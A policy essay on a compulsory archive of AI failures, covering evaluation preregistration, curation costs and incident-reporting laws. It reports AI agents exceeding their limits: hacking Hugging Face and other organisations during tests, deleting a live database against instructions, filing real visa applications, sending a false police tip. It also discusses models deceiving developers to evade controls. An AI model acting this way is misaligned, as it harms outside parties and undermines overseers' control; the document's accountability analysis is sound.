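Economists have also adopted registration, in a looser form. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the studies before the studies ended, and for 44 of these they included a pre-analysis plan, a detailed statement of the hypotheses they would test and how.

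In economics, registration alone had no detectable effect on p-hacking or publication bias. Studies with an analysis plan had less of both, at least around the 5% threshold. The main economics registry requires very little information, so an author can register a study and still decide almost everything later. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require a full analysis plan at registration either, but it does require a primary outcome. Medical researchers have more standard outcomes than economists, so naming one probably leaves them fewer choices.

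Brodeur and colleagues warn that a compulsory plan might work less well. The researchers who wrote plans mostly did so by choice, and those who didn't want to be bound could satisfy a rule by writing a vague plan.

### Thirty failures out of how many?

A repository of AI failures would not include a list of missing studies like the one Oostrom used, or the total needed to calculate a failure rate.

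Suppose a company deposits 30 cases in which its assistant revealed a customer's private data. The records could look identical whether the company found them in 100 tests or in 100,000. In the first case, the assistant failed 30% of the time and is plainly unfit for use. In the second, it failed 0.03% of the time, which is far safer but may still be too often, since an assistant that handles a million similar requests a day would leak data about 300 times a day.

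Counting failures can put companies in the wrong order. If one company's system fails in 0.1% of 30,000 tests and a rival's fails in 10% of 100 tests, the first company deposits 30 failures and the second deposits 10. The first looks three times worse, although its system is 100 times less likely to fail. The Agent Incident Registry has no denominators, so it can't correct for this.

Asking depositors for the number of tests would solve part of the problem, but a company could still leave out whole evaluations that went badly. Suppose it runs five evaluations of 200 tests each and reports only three, with 30 failures in 600 tests, so the failure rate appears to be 5%. If the company had registered all five in advance, readers would know that 400 tests were missing. The true rate could be as low as 3% (30 in 1,000) if the missing tests all went well, or as high as 43% (430 in 1,000) if they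 all failed. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it shows that the 5% is unreliable, and readers would know which two evaluations to ask about.

A denominator also needs a clear unit, because running ten prompts 10,000 times each gives 100,000 tests but covers only ten situations. Tests in which experts try to break a system will produce far more failures than ordinary use, so a database should never combine the two counts. Nobody can register each ordinary conversation beforehand, so the company would have to report how many times people used the system in a given period.

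### Registering AI evaluations

AI researchers rarely register evaluations in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences do not require it. Several recent papers propose changing this.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes the shortest list of things to register. Before deciding whether to release a system, a company would register the categories of harm it will test for, the failure rates it wants to detect, how it will choose the tests, and what result would change its decision. The failure rate it wants to detect determines how many tests it needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries, it must run about 3,000 independent tests. If a company registered this target but ran only 200 tests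 and found no failures, it could not present that result as proof of safety.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) guides evaluators through setting goals, designing tests, and writing a plan and registering it before they start. Evaluators may change the plan later if they document and justify the change, which is also the standard Goldacre and colleagues applied to trials. Carro and colleagues compare AI companies' incentives to those of drug companies. They complain that the largest developers disclose little in their published reports about why they chose certain benchmarks or whether they ran others and left out the results.

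Other proposals would add registration to existing paperwork. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for describing AI evaluations, has a field for a public, dated plan written before anyone built the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that conferences and journals ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why. It also proposes that reviewers ask how many configurations of model and prompt the authors tried, which would give readers another total against which to judge the reported results.

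The few attempts to preregister AI studies suggest that the plans would need to be detailed, as in economics. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a preregistered study of how a model's scaffolding affects its measured safety, lists 29 kinds of choice an analyst could make. It found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. A registration containing only "we will test whether scaffolding makes the model less safe" would have permitted either conclusion.

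Outcome switching would be easy too. A company might register "the share of conversations in which the model gives instructions for making a weapon" and later report the share in which the instructions were complete and correct. Both are reasonable measures of safety, but the second figure would almost certainly be lower. Outside researchers are tempted to choose the measure that gives the higher figure, because a paper about an alarming failure attracts more attention. A registered definition of failure would restrain both groups.

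An AI developer can also run an evaluation overnight, see the score, and only then register the plan as if it had been written beforehand. Drug trials largely avoid this problem because a company can't learn a trial's result before treating patients.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a test of models that did not exist yet. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, settings, scoring rules and criteria for choosing future models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They then ran the same tests on the six eligible models that came out afterwards. Nobody could have tried the analysis on those models in advance and adjusted it to get a better result.

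This works for outsiders, but a developer has access to its own model long before release. It would have to register before it finished training the model, or let someone else hold the test questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access, mainly because models do better on public ones over time. This would also stop a developer from practising on a test before registering it.

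Some failures can't be planned for. Testers who try to break a system follow up whatever looks promising, and a strict plan could discourage them from pursuing a surprise. For this kind of work, a developer could register who will test the system, for how long and with what access, and afterwards report every session, including those that found nothing. Failures that nobody was looking for would still go into the database, labelled as unplanned.

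## What deposit and curation cost, and who pays

Registering evaluations and depositing failures would both take engineers' time, and a database would need staff to check the submissions. In biology, published estimates and a calculation from one archive's budget put the cost of a record between about $200 and $1,300. Much of the spread arises because the figures cover different things.

### What a database spends on a record

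EcoCyc, a database on the bacterium *E. coli*, has the cheapest careful curation on record. Its curators read journal articles, enter the findings in a structured form with about 350 fields, and write short reviews of genes. Karp (2016) calculated in *How much does curation cost?* that EcoCyc spent $2.1 million on curation over five years and covered 9,606 more articles, or $219 an article.

That sum pays for the curators and their managers, but not for software, the website, quality assurance or outreach. Karp excluded these because a database would still need them if it replaced its curators with volunteers or text-mining programs. EcoCyc also saved money by employing curators in Mexico and Australia. Karp estimates that the cost would have been about $320 with American curators.

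Karp then compared the $219 with the cost of the research. If a typical NIH grant is worth $250,000 a year and produces one paper a year, curation adds 0.088% to that cost. The one paper a year is an assumption, and two papers would double the share to about 0.18%.

*Structural biology data archiving* (Kleywegt, Velankar and Patwardhan, 2018) reports an estimate that keeping a structure in the Protein Data Bank forever costs about 1% of what it cost to determine, but doesn't show the calculation. The bank's US centre, RCSB PDB, assumes in *Impact* that producing a structure again would cost $100,000 on average, so 1% would be about $1,000. Terwilliger and Bricogne cite about $70,000 per structure for laboratories that solve structures in bulk, which would make it about $700.

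The US centre's budget provides a check on this. Rutgers University's *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports $49.4 million in funding for core operations through 2028, and *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* says the early-2024 renewal lasts five years. That is about $9.9 million a year. The centre processed 7,651 new entries in 2024, according to wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025). Dividing the annual funding by the number of entries gives about $1,290 an entry.

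The same calculation for 2019 to 2023, with $34.3 million and 32,120 entries, gives about $1,070 per entry. For 2025 it gives roughly $1,130, if the centre kept its share of the world's deposits through the end of the year. So the cost per entry has changed little, even before allowing for inflation.

But the $1,290 covers more than checking one structure. The same budget pays for the centre's website, its teaching materials, the weekly release of everyone's new entries and the upkeep of all the old ones. It also leaves out some costs. The RCSB PDB Advisory Committee's *Report of July 29, 2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) mentions that a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre does some of the weekly calculations at no charge to the Protein Data Bank.

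Checking entries may be a small part of the total cost. In December 2025 PDBj carried a notice congratulating Deborah Harrus, a curator at the European centre since 2019, on processing more than 10,000 entries, which is roughly 1,500 a year, or about one per working hour. If a curator costs $120,000 a year with overheads, checking an entry costs about $80. Harrus is probably faster than most, since few curators get such a notice, but even at half that speed the curator's time would be about an eighth of the $1,290.

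Curators have become faster because software does more of the work. The advisory committee found that the number of entries each curator processes in a year had doubled in the decade since the bank introduced its current deposit system. The US centre is now trying to save time on depositors' questions too. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* describes a language-model system that supports depositors by looking up documents.

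Burley and colleagues reported in 2017 that depositors made major corrections to about 25% of new structures after feedback from curators and the validation report.

### How far to trust these figures

Most of these estimates come from people who run databases and who benefit if curation looks cheap beside research. Karp's group runs EcoCyc, and the article was a reply to NIH officials who had published concerns about the cost of curation. Kleywegt and colleagues work at the institute that hosts the European branch of the Protein Data Bank.

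The people who run the archives also benefit if the archives look valuable, and their estimates of that value deserve more suspicion. RCSB PDB puts the cost of replacing the whole archive at more than $20 billion, which assumes that somebody would want to solve every structure again. Burley and colleagues cite an estimate that the US website alone is worth $5.5 billion a year. That estimate is based on what people earn during the time they spend using the site and its data, so it would rise if the website became slower and people had to spend longer on it.

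The cost per entry is more reliable, because calculating it takes only a budget and a count of entries. It is also close to the 1% that Kleywegt and colleagues report.

The comparison with research costs is less useful for AI. A laboratory has already spent about $100,000 on a structure, so another $1,000 to preserve it is easy to justify. When a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, nobody has paid to produce the failure, and there is no research budget to take 1% of. It would be better to compare the cost of deposit with the cost of investigating the failure, or of letting it happen again at another company, although neither has a standard price.

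### What depositors spend

An archive's budget omits the time of the people who fill in the forms. For clinical trials the US government has to estimate it. The *Burden Statement* for ClinicalTrials.gov gives these averages for one trial:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Register the trial | 8 |
| Update the registration eight times, at 2 hours each | 16 |
| Post the results | 40 |
| Make two substantive updates to the results | 10 |
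| Total | 74 |

(The wording leaves it unclear whether the last 10 hours cover both updates or each one. If each, the total is 84.)

At an assumed $75 an hour, 74 hours cost $5,550, several times what the Protein Data Bank's US centre spends on an entry. Reporting a trial's results takes five times as long as registering it, so the extra work probably explains some of the missed deadlines.

NIH expects sponsors to spend a total of 1,411,181 hours a year on the registry, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Seeks Approval to Keep Tracking Clinical Trial Data*. That is the working time of nearly 900 people at 1,600 hours a year each. NIH estimated 1,072,306 hours in its 2020 notice on govinfo and 1,219,801 in 2022, so the total has grown by about a third since 2020. NIH says in each notice that sponsors bear no cost other than their time. At $75 an hour, that time is now worth about $106 million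 a year.

NIH made these estimates of the burden of its own forms, and it has some reason to keep them low because it wants permission to keep using the forms.

### When money or staff run short

Even a database that a whole field relies on can lose its funding. *How to make deposition of images a reality* (Guss and McMahon, 2014) cites the Biological Magnetic Resonance Data Bank, which holds the experimental data behind NMR structures, as a warning. The US National Library of Medicine was not going to renew the data bank's grant after late 2014. The data bank survived, with over 12,000 entries in 2018, and by 2025 it had moved to UConn Health in Connecticut, the address given in *Streamlining OneDep Depositions of Multiple Related 3DEM Entries with pdb_extract* (Flatt, Shao and colleagues, 2025).

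The Protein Ensemble Database, a smaller archive for proteins without a fixed shape, suspended submissions in January 2016 and still had only 24 entries when Kleywegt and colleagues described it two years later. They don't give a reason for the suspension.

*Working in biocuration*, a study of curators' experiences, describes funding as precarious for almost all databases, including very popular ones. Some databases close, and others depend on volunteers. The Protein Data Bank is unusually secure, but in 2025 advisers to its US centre said uncertainty over federal money was one reason the centre was struggling to recruit a new director.

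A database can also fall behind without losing its funding. The US National Vulnerability Database catalogues software security flaws, and its staff add a severity score and a list of affected products to each one. In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, sharply cut back this work, and flaws piled up without analysis. NIST brought in a contractor that spring and by March 2025 was processing flaws about as fast as before the slowdown, but submissions had risen 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

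The vulnerability database is probably the closest precedent for AI failure cases. Software companies and outside researchers report the flaws, the number they find depends on how hard they look, and the database can't control how quickly reports arrive. Mandatory deposit of AI failures could cause a similar jump in reports in its first year, before anyone knew how many staff to hire.

### Who could pay

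Taxpayers fund the Protein Data Bank's US centre through the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and three NIH institutes. Depositors and readers pay nothing.

Other archives charge either users or depositors. Users pay for the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds structures of small molecules. In 2013, Dryad, a general archive for research data, announced that it would charge depositors about $70 for the data from each publication, plus about $10 for each gigabyte beyond the first ten. The price is low because the service is simpler, since an archive that accepts data from every field can't have a specialist work on each deposit.

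Neither subscriptions nor upfront fees suit AI failures very well. Subscriptions would shut out many of the independent researchers the database is for. Guss and McMahon wondered whether an upfront fee would discourage scientists from depositing data that had not led to a paper. The incentive would be worse for AI, because under a fee per failure, the company that looks hardest for failures would pay the most.

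An annual charge on large developers, based on revenue or number of users, would avoid this problem and, unlike a five-year grant, would grow with the industry. But a government would have to collect it, because a database that depended on voluntary contributions would find it hard to overrule the developers who funded it.

### Sorting AI reports by software

The AI Incident Database gives a rough idea of how much labour a record takes. With two incident editors, it added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about five and a half hours of editing per incident if both worked on them full time. They probably do other work too, so the true figure could be much lower.

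Editors decide whether a new report describes an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tests software for part of this task, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database. A small language model turned the title and text of each report and each incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then ranked the incidents by how similar their numbers were to the report's.

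The program's top three suggestions included the right incident for 98% of the test reports, compared with 58% for a standard method that matches words instead of meanings. When the program used only titles instead of the full text, its score dropped to 77%. It ran on an ordinary computer with a consumer graphics card, so the computing would cost very little.

The test was easier than an editor's job. Every report in it belonged to an incident already in the database, so the result doesn't show whether the program can recognise a new incident. Since editors write the incident descriptions from the reports, some descriptions may have come from the same report the program had to match. When Russo and colleagues trained the program only on older reports and gradually added newer ones, its score ranged from 88% to 95%. They have not yet tested it in the editors' daily work.

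If deposit were mandatory, this kind of software could group the reports from 300 hospitals that received the same wrong dose, so a curator would have to study the cause only once. It can't determine whether the company described the failure honestly.

### A budget for 1,000 deposits and for 100,000

Nobody knows how many failures a deposit rule would bring in, so it is worth working out the cost for a small scheme and a large one. The budget below is an illustration, with these assumptions:

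- A curator costs $120,000 a year and spends 1,600 hours checking records, which makes $75 an hour.
- Each record takes three hours to check. This lies between the one hour at the Protein Data Bank and the five and a half at the AI Incident Database.
- Software, security, management and legal advice cost $2 million a year, however many records arrive.
- Each record includes a 10-megabyte log. Guss and McMahon cite a cost of over $1 million a year to handle 50 terabytes of crystallographers' raw data, or about $20,000 a terabyte.
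- The company spends eight hours on each deposit, the same as for registering a trial, also at $75 an hour.

| Yearly cost | 1,000 deposits | 100,000 deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Checking records | $225,000 | $22.5 million |
| Software, security, management, legal advice | $2 million | $2 million |
| Storage | $200 | $20,000 |
| Database's total | $2.2 million | $24.5 million |
| Database's cost per deposit | $2,225 | $245 |
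| Companies' own time | $600,000 | $60 million |

The small scheme would cost less than a quarter of what the Protein Data Bank's US centre spends, and two curators could do the checking. The large one would need about 190 curators and two and a half times the US centre's budget.

Storage adds little to the cost at either size, unless the records include video or complete copies of the software. Guss and McMahon point out that agreeing on which raw data to discard may cost more than keeping all of it. This is almost certainly true for text logs.

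The other assumptions are much less certain. The next table changes one at a time:

| Assumption changed | 1,000 deposits | 100,000 deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs of $1–4 million | Database: $1.2–4.2 million | Database: $23.5–26.5 million |
| Checking takes 1–6 hours | Database: $2.1–2.5 million | Database: $9.5–47 million |
| Depositing takes 1–40 hours | Companies: $75,000–3 million | Companies: $7.5–300 million |

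Fixed costs matter most for a small database, but as it grows, the time per record matters far more, and the companies' time matters even more. The top of that range, 40 hours, is how long a sponsor needs to post a trial's results. The bottom is plausible only if the company's logging software fills in most of the form. Money spent early on that software would probably save more than any cut to the database's own office costs.

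Curators could also check fewer records by hand. If they examined only 10,000 of the 100,000 deposits and software screened the rest, the budget would drop from $24.5 million to about $4.3 million. More errors would get through, perhaps many more, given how often new protein structures need major corrections. Curators could examine every case of death or serious injury and a random sample of the others, then use the sample to estimate and publish the error rate among the records nobody had read.

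## Who could make deposit compulsory for AI

A database of AI failures needs somebody who can make developers contribute to it. Journals did this for protein structures and gene sequences, and journals and governments did it together for trials. Journals have much less power over AI developers. Governments have begun to pass reporting laws, but these require companies to send a short report to an official rather than deposit a full record in an archive. None of these laws clearly covered the best-known failure of 2026.

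### Conferences, journals and funders

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires a checklist with each paper on which authors state whether they have released their data and code. Under the 2025 rules, authors could answer "no" and explain why, and reviewers could not reject a paper for that alone unless the code was central to it. But authors who introduced a new dataset or benchmark had to supply the data with machine-readable metadata, or the organisers could reject the paper without review.

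So a conference can enforce deposit. But the stricter rule covers only the tests, and no major AI conference or journal appears to require authors to deposit transcripts of models failing them. Research funders require less. The US National Science Foundation requires a data-sharing plan with each application but leaves much of the content to the applicant. No large funder of AI safety research appears to require grantees to deposit the failures they find.

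Conferences could require deposit with little effort. If a paper reports that a model leaked private data, the organisers could ask for the accession number of the logs before accepting the paper. The authors already have the logs and want to be published. Funders could ask the same of independent testers, many of whom rely on grants.

The rule would still miss most of the failures that matter, because nobody writes a paper about them. In the Agent Incident Registry, research demonstrations account for only 3 of the 184 cases with realised harm. The largest developers also pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites, where no journal editor can require them to deposit cases.

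### What the reporting laws require

The European Union and three American states have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. The table draws on Sidhu and colleagues and on *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta's 2026 overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
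| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | A "serious incident", defined as above | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some kinds of deception by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
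| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | 72 hours | A state agency |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | 72 hours | A state agency |

The states set a very high threshold for a catastrophe of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the government and the public would hear of such a disaster anyway.

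The state laws also cover only developers of frontier models, which New York identifies by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is a poor guide to the risk from agents, which depends more on how much autonomy an agent has, where it works and what tools it can use. A company that publishes a model's weights can't observe what goes wrong when other people run the model. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole chain from developer to deployer.

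Other researchers can neither study nor cite a report filed under any of these laws, so it is not a deposit. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary of the incident. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the public will get only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. A researcher could learn from that summary how many incidents occurred, but could not reexamine what caused any of them.

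Even officials may get too little information about serious AI incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California still has to make sure companies give the government enough of it. The report also says the state now has to choose how to sort the information it receives.

A legislature could make a single filing serve as both a report to the authority and a deposit in a public archive. The company would file a full record, which the authority would see at once, and the archive would release a redacted version after a hold period. Crystallographers accepted a hold of this kind in 1989. This arrangement depends on the authority receiving the full record, which existing state laws don't require.

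### The Hugging Face case

A security breach disclosed in the summer of 2026 was a hard test of these laws. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the breach came from its own agents, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. At least one of the models behind them was not yet public.

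Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so three of the four triggers in SB 53 did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena split it into parts:

| What the clause requires | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deception to get round its developer's controls | Arguable, because public accounts don't show whether the agents tried to hide what they did |
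| It did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | Arguably yes, since the test was of hacking skill and nobody planned an attack on a real company |
| The behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to establish |

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials decided the breach fell below the law's threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill instead of vetoing it.

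Arnold and Llerena dislike the clause's circularity. An official would need the logs and prompts to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the company has to report only if the model did deceive it.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article for the view that the Act arguably would not cover the breach, because it involved no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

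The AI Office then decided that it needed more information. It sent formal questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

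So the same breach required no report in California and led to an inadequate one in Brussels. Outside researchers know as much as they do because OpenAI did more than any of the laws required, choosing to publish a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. But a company that volunteers information also decides how much to share, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions open.

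Companies handled other cases less well. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then it wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta, who describe both cases, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

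A 72-hour reporting limit that starts at discovery does not shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. Such a limit could even reward a company for monitoring its agents less closely. A deposit rule should therefore require the dates of both the failure and its discovery, so that readers can see how long the failure went unnoticed.

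Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made the request in August, though it had opposed the law. This is some evidence that a large developer can tolerate stricter reporting. But OpenAI did not ask for public deposit, and it may have acted partly because a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

### Washington's voluntary approach

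No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout. At least two bills in Congress would change that, in opposite ways.

H.R. 9333 comes closest to a shared archive. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). The bill would have NIST, the federal standards institute, set up a programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures, with common definitions and a national database (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). Reporting would be voluntary. The Protein Data Bank also started with voluntary deposits, and it grew very slowly.

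H.R. 9477, listed in U.S. Congress records as the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), followed a week later. According to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, the bill would require companies to notify a federal department within seven days. The report would have to cover when the company discovered the incident, which safeguards failed and how the company responded. That is more than the states require, but the summary doesn't mention a public database. A legislator who wanted compulsory deposit could combine the duty in H.R. 9477 with the database in H.R. 9333.

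The White House moved faster than Congress. In October its new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process. Hoefer doesn't mention any penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

The same month, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has the most useful definitions in any official text so far, though it uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI:

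- A control incident is an occasion when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company suffers.
- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions do not depend on luck in the way the harm-based ones do. An agent's deletion of a live database on Replit would count, because the user had told it to change nothing. Hoefer suggests that an Anthropic model's filing of real visa applications during a test would count too.

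The agencies' definitions still leave out many failures. If an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. A hospital system that recommends ten times the right dose is also left out, because it has made a mistake without breaking a limit. The definitions suit runaway agents, so a deposit rule that borrowed them would need others for ordinary errors.

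The practices also include collecting and keeping evidence, working out the cause, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. A company that followed all ten would already have most of the material for a deposit, but there is no archive to receive it. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST was still listing the sharing of incident information as future work in November, after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

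### How much to make compulsory

Supporters of compulsory reporting disagree about how much to require. CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind Dixon and Frase's template, argued in an earlier paper for a hybrid system with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists would have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate significant cases. CSET based its argument on healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, and on transport, where investigation boards traced root causes and turned them into safety measures.

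*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) supports part of this. It reviews nine safety-critical industries in the United States and finds that extra reporting channels add information. By one estimate, the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

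But Wei and Heim also found that a single system rarely both teaches an industry and holds companies to account, because people won't speak candidly to an agency that might fine them for what they say. They propose separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that lets the public trigger audits. This is a problem for compulsory deposit, which is meant to help the industry learn but relies on penalties. The trial registry partly avoids it, because the law punishes a sponsor for failing to post results, whatever those results show. A deposit rule could likewise fine a company only for a late, missing or false record.

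GovAI wants to widen compulsory reporting. Its brief recommends that companies report near misses as well as incidents, including those during training, testing and internal use, and that outsiders investigate the serious ones. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve and try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. Its best evidence is that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms' own announcements, rather than through existing reporting duties.

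Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argues against a broad reporting duty in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He expects a sweeping rule to burden developers and collect unneeded information, and would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. In the same article, The Future Society, a non-profit that supports a national database, proposes compulsory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, with voluntary reports of near misses.

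The summer's events count against both narrower plans. The Future Society's list would probably have let OpenAI decide whether to report the Hugging Face breach, as California's law did. Thierer's version might have covered the breach, but only if someone had already named autonomous hacking as a critical capability. Thierer's worry about volume is still fair, since agents may produce thousands of near misses. A sensible compromise would require full records for incidents and for the near misses that came closest to serious harm, and simple counts for the rest.

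Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A company could send a short notice at first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem, report less urgent events periodically, and anonymise and combine its reports. The first two ideas would work for deposit, but combining reports would not, because the individual cases would be lost. They also warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, a company can avoid the duty by assessing less, so the law also needs to set a minimum amount of testing.

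McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, which is the most cautious of these positions and the easiest to carry out. McGregor welcomes the voluntary start in H.R. 9333 but expects a political fight over its terms and thresholds. But many harmful failures involve no attacker, and McGregor and Kathrin Grosse have warned that security reporting methods fit other kinds of incident badly. An archive that began with security might therefore have to redesign its reporting form when it broadened, so it would be wise to include general fields for harm and cause from the start.

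### The fear of lawsuits

Companies' strongest reason to resist is probably the one McGregor gave, that a record of a failure can become evidence. Thierer thinks the prospect of litigation would make a reporting mandate unlikely ever to take effect. Hoefer is more sympathetic to reporting but agrees that this is a problem, and adds that regulators and prosecutors could also use a candid report against the company.

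Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that reporting lowers a company's legal risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a history of reporting and fixing failures is evidence that it did. This is true for a company that fixed the problem, but not for one whose records show that it knew about a dangerous fault and shipped the product anyway. Those are the records other developers could learn most from.

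When the European Commission published its reporting template for the most powerful models, it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This keeps the act of reporting from being held against a company, but the facts in the report could still help someone who sues. The law firm Latham & Watkins also warns that companies that break the reporting rules may face civil claims from users.

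American aviation law goes further by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, although the parties can still use the underlying facts. An AI safe harbour could similarly bar the deposited record as evidence while still letting an injured person demand the original logs from the company and question its engineers. The company would lose the protection if it deposited late or left out something it knew.

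This would not remove the risk altogether. Many people would discover from a public record that they have a claim they would otherwise have missed. A company's lawyers will see that as a drawback even if no jury ever reads the record, though victims would welcome it. A hold period could only delay the effect, and a legislature that wants useful records will probably have to accept some extra lawsuits.

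Fear of prosecution seems less justified, at least for hacking by agents. The main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta note that there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts on its own.

### Fines, contracts and market access

A deposit rule also needs an enforcer, and the EU appears to have the strongest formal powers. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that fails to report can be fined up to 3% of its yearly global sales or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with €20 billion in sales, 3% is €600 million. Authorities can also restrict a product's distribution or order its withdrawal. In the United States, by comparison, a sponsor could owe at most about $5.5 million a year for an overdue trial.

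Control over market access is the more promising of these powers. An AI developer that wants European customers depends on the European Commission much as a drug company depends on the FDA after its product is approved. But the Commission can only enforce the duties in the AI Act, which requires developers to report to the AI Office and does not require them to deposit failure cases in a public archive. The AI Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 people when the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

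A large customer could require deposit without a new law. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes a proposed programme under which US Defense Department staff and contractors could report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The department could go further and write deposit into its contracts, so that a supplier with undeposited failures could not renew. The buyer could still withhold renewal after a failure, whereas a journal has nothing left to withhold once it has published a paper. Hospital groups and banks could use the same clause.

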